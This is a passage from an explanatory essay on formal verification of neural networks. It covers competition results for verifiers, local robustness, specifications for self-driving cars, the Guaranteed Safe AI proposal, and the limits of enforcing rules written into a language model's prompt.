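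The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, though some allowed only a single pixel to change. It managed only 123 of 200 for two vision transformers with about 70,000 weights each. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models, and their calculations are harder to bound than those of ReLU nodes. The people who supplied these two had deliberately made them small.

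Rounding can also make a claimed proof unreliable. Reluplex used rounded numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. They measured the rounding error from time to time and corrected it if it grew too large. Rounding remains a problem in 2026, because many verifiers treat a network as if it used exact real numbers, while the code that runs the network rounds at each step. If an input is very close to the line between two answers, the proof and the running network may disagree.

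Verifiers also have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. A program that claims a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it, but the organisers accept a claimed proof without seeing it unless a competitor finds a counterexample.

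In the vision transformer test, a program called ACT, which came tenth overall, claimed to have proved all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. It may have a better method for transformers, or it may have a bug. Whoever prepared the test had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so the test is poor at exposing false claims. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check, which McCarthy said had been the plan for ordinary programs from the beginning. Such proofs may be increasingly needed, since an AI coding tool wrote the second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, under the direction of two researchers over two months.

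### A pedestrian has no formula

A self-driving car's camera might produce images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, each with three colour values. We could try to write a property for its recognition software in the same style as those for ACAS Xu:

for every image x, if x shows a pedestrian, then label(x) = "pedestrian".

The second half is fine, but the first half requires a formula that takes 1.8 million numbers and determines whether they show a pedestrian. It would have to cover people in wheelchairs, people carrying ladders and people half hidden by a van, but not statues or posters. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, which is why people train a network instead. Seshia and colleagues say that writing a specification may even be impossible when a task involves a version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human.

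The difficulty comes from the task rather than from neural networks. If someone wrote a pedestrian detector as a thousand readable rules, a proof that it works would still need the same missing formula. Rushby had encountered this problem with programs that classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Machine learning has made it more common because it lets people build programs for tasks they could not have described.

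Developers instead have a collection of images that people have labelled. The labels specify the correct output for those images only, and the car will never encounter exactly the same images on the road.

### Robustness in place of correctness

Most of the image tests in the competition are about a property called local robustness. Let x be a particular input and δ a small number. A network is δ-locally robust at x if

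for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, label(x′) = label(x).

Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in x and x′. For an image, the property means that changing each colour value by up to δ cannot change the label. The property became important because researchers had found that tiny changes, sometimes too small for a person to notice, could make networks misclassify images they had previously got right.

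The formula contains nothing specific to pedestrians, so a verifier can check it for any classifier. Katz and colleagues also checked it for one of the ACAS Xu networks, at five arbitrary inputs. At one input, the network was robust for δ = 0.025, but for δ = 0.05 a small change could alter the advice. At another, proving robustness took six seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

Robustness is used as a substitute for correctness, but some inaccurate networks are also very robust. For example, a network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust. If a network mistakes a cyclist for a lamp post, a proof of robustness at that image shows that it makes the same mistake on every similar image.

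A useful network cannot be robust at every image. Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, as in most image files, and that a network is robust at every image for δ = 1/255, so that changing each colour value by at most 1/255 never changes the label. We can turn any photo of a pedestrian into any photo of an empty road in at most 255 such changes, so the two photos have the same label. The same argument applies to any two images, so the network gives every image the same label and is useless.

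Developers therefore require robustness only around chosen images, normally ones that people have labelled. A proof then shows that the network gives the person's label to every image that differs only slightly from the labelled one. This is useful if someone might tamper with the image, but it gives little evidence that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new photo, which will differ far more from all the chosen images.

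Robustness also has a price. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks that developers trained to be easy to verify, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories:

| Largest change allowed to each colour value | Test photos classified correctly | Test photos classified correctly with a proof of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

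The network built to withstand larger changes misclassifies more than 40% of the photos even when they are unaltered, so it would probably be the worse choice for a car.

### Specifying the whole car

Seshia and colleagues suggest writing a specification for the whole car instead of for the recognition software. For example, Φ could require that a moving car always stay at least a certain distance from every object. This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because an object has a physical position whatever kind of object it is.

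A simplified calculation shows what such a proof would involve. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), takes half a second to react and then slows down by 6 metres per second every second. Before it stops, it covers

15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m.

If it must stop at least 2 metres from any stationary object, it has to detect the object from at least 28.25 metres away. We can then prove Φ for stationary objects from two assumptions:

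- The brakes and the road allow the car to slow down at that rate.
- The software reports every object in the car's path before the car is within 28.25 metres of it.

The proof is sound, and it gives the developers of the recognition software an exact target. But the original problem remains, because only testing can show whether the software meets that target. By the 3/n rule, the software would have to process about three million randomly chosen objects without a miss to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses at most one in a million. The first assumption can also fail, because on ice the car might slow down by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would then need 120 metres to stop.

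Seshia and colleagues propose checking such assumptions with a run-time monitor while the car drives. The car can measure whether its wheels are slipping, but it can't easily tell that its camera has missed a person unless a second sensor, such as radar, detects them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues have proposed applying this pattern to AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a car. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

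- a world model, which describes how the system's environment behaves and how the system affects it
- a safety specification, which says what must not happen
- a verifier, which supplies the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model

These correspond closely to E, Φ and the program that checks them. The main addition is that the guarantee can be a probability. A verifier might establish that, if the world model is right,

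P(the system violates the specification) ≤ 0.00001.

The definition does not require anyone to understand the system's weights. AALPS, the program for loading army aircraft, would qualify if it had an output checker that had been proved correct. The world model would be the physics of balance, the specification would be the limits on the centre of gravity, and the planner could be a neural network of any size. For a task this narrow, the proposal describes sound engineering that already exists. The dispute is over whether it can work for a system that gives medical advice or runs a business.

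Smith's argument about models leads directly to one objection. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so somebody has to show that the world model is accurate, and a proof can't do that. The proposal addresses part of this objection by requiring only that the world model be detailed enough for the specification and the setting in which people use the system. A model for loading aircraft, for instance, can leave out the weather in another country. But it is hard to know which details are safe to leave out. The designers of the warning system at Thule presumably thought they could safely leave out the moon.

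The proposal also allows for uncertainty, because the guarantee can use several world models, each with a probability. Suppose engineers give 90 per cent of the probability to a model in which the car hits someone on one trip in a million, and 10 per cent to a model in which it does so on one trip in 10,000. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0000109,

or about one trip in 92,000. This calculation is right if one of the models is right. If both leave out children who run into the road from behind parked cars, the true risk could be much higher.

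Engineers could set aside some probability for the case in which every model is wrong, and assume the worst about it:

P(harm) ≤ P(every model is wrong) + P(harm, if some model is right).

If they are 99 per cent sure of their models, the first term is 1 per cent, and they cannot promise a risk below that, however good the verifier is. To promise a lower risk, they would need more evidence about the world, such as years of data from real roads.

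Another safeguard in the proposal is to overapproximate, which means building a model that includes everything that could happen and some things that could not. A model of traffic might let other drivers swerve at any moment. Such a model is less likely to omit a real danger, but Seshia and colleagues had warned about this method in 2017. If the other cars in the model can do almost anything, almost any journey can end in a crash, and the verifier will reject every design. Engineers have to exclude some behaviour to get a useful result, and each exclusion is an assumption that might be false.

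Another objection is that some requirements are hard to specify formally. "Stay 2 metres away from every object" is easy to formalise, but "do not harm the patient" is not. Every antibiotic harms some patients, so a program forbidden to cause any harm could not prescribe one. The specification would have to define how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and specialists disagree about that, as MYCIN's judges did.

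The proposal lets developers use a set of specifications instead of one. They could demand a treatment that satisfies every specialist, but for some patients there might not be one. Or they could weight each specialist's view, but then the guarantee depends on someone's choice of weights. Neither method covers a harm that none of the specialists thought of.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this approach through a programme called Safeguarded AI. If such a system relies on proofs about the weights themselves, it will need better verifiers than those in the 2026 competition, where the best one failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers with 70,000 weights. Output checkers avoid that limit, but they still need a world model and a specification, which better verifiers will not supply.

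### A language model with its rules in plain text

A hospital could put a rule in a language model's prompt, such as "Never recommend penicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy on record." A pharmacist can read and correct this rule, as with a rule in a knowledge base, but there is no inference engine proven to make the output obey it. The network processes the rule as more text, and may follow it, misinterpret it or stop following it partway through a long conversation.

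We can still try to state the property:

for every conversation x in which the record lists a penicillin allergy, the model's reply to x does not recommend penicillin.

The first part is manageable if the record has a fixed format, but the second is not, because a reply can recommend penicillin by a brand name, in another language or as "the same tablets as last time". We could use a cruder rule, such as banning the word "penicillin" from replies. A program can check any one reply against this rule, but the rule would also forbid "Do not take penicillin."

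Current verifiers cannot handle even the crude version, because it covers too many conversations. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts made of 100 of these. Nobody can test them all, and they do not form a simple range like "ρ is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet".

One test in the competition uses sentences and shows how researchers get around this. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 weights sorts these lists into two classes. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers produced variations with the same meaning and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier had to show that the network puts every point in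 the box into the right class.

The two best programs answered all 1,080 of these questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But the proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a new wording of the same question could fall outside the box. The counterexamples are hard to interpret because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence.

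*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to certify that the whole of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would still choose the same next word or fragment after very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 or 54 per cent of 50 samples, depending on the size of the safety margin. Some certificates issued with the smaller margin were wrong. The researchers found no errors in 150 checks of GPT-2 with the larger margin. This is encouraging, but it is a test result rather than a proof. Even if the checks had been independent, the error rate could be as high as 2 per cent under the 3/n rule.

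This is local robustness again, for a single fragment of a reply. Replacing one word with another would normally change the numbers by far more than 0.002, so the certificate doesn't apply if a patient phrases the question differently. It also doesn't cover what the reply means, so a model that reliably ignored the hospital's rule could pass.

The hospital can prove more about the code around the model. It could require the model to choose a drug from a list, and have an ordinary program remove every type of penicillin from that list whenever the patient's record shows a penicillin allergy. The proof would be as short as the one for the original antibiotic adviser, and it would hold for any language model, however badly trained. It would still depend on the allergy being on record, as the earlier proof did, and it would cover only the choice from the list. If the model can also write to the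 patient, it might still mention that penicillin usually works well for this sort of infection, and the hospital could only estimate how often that happens by testing.
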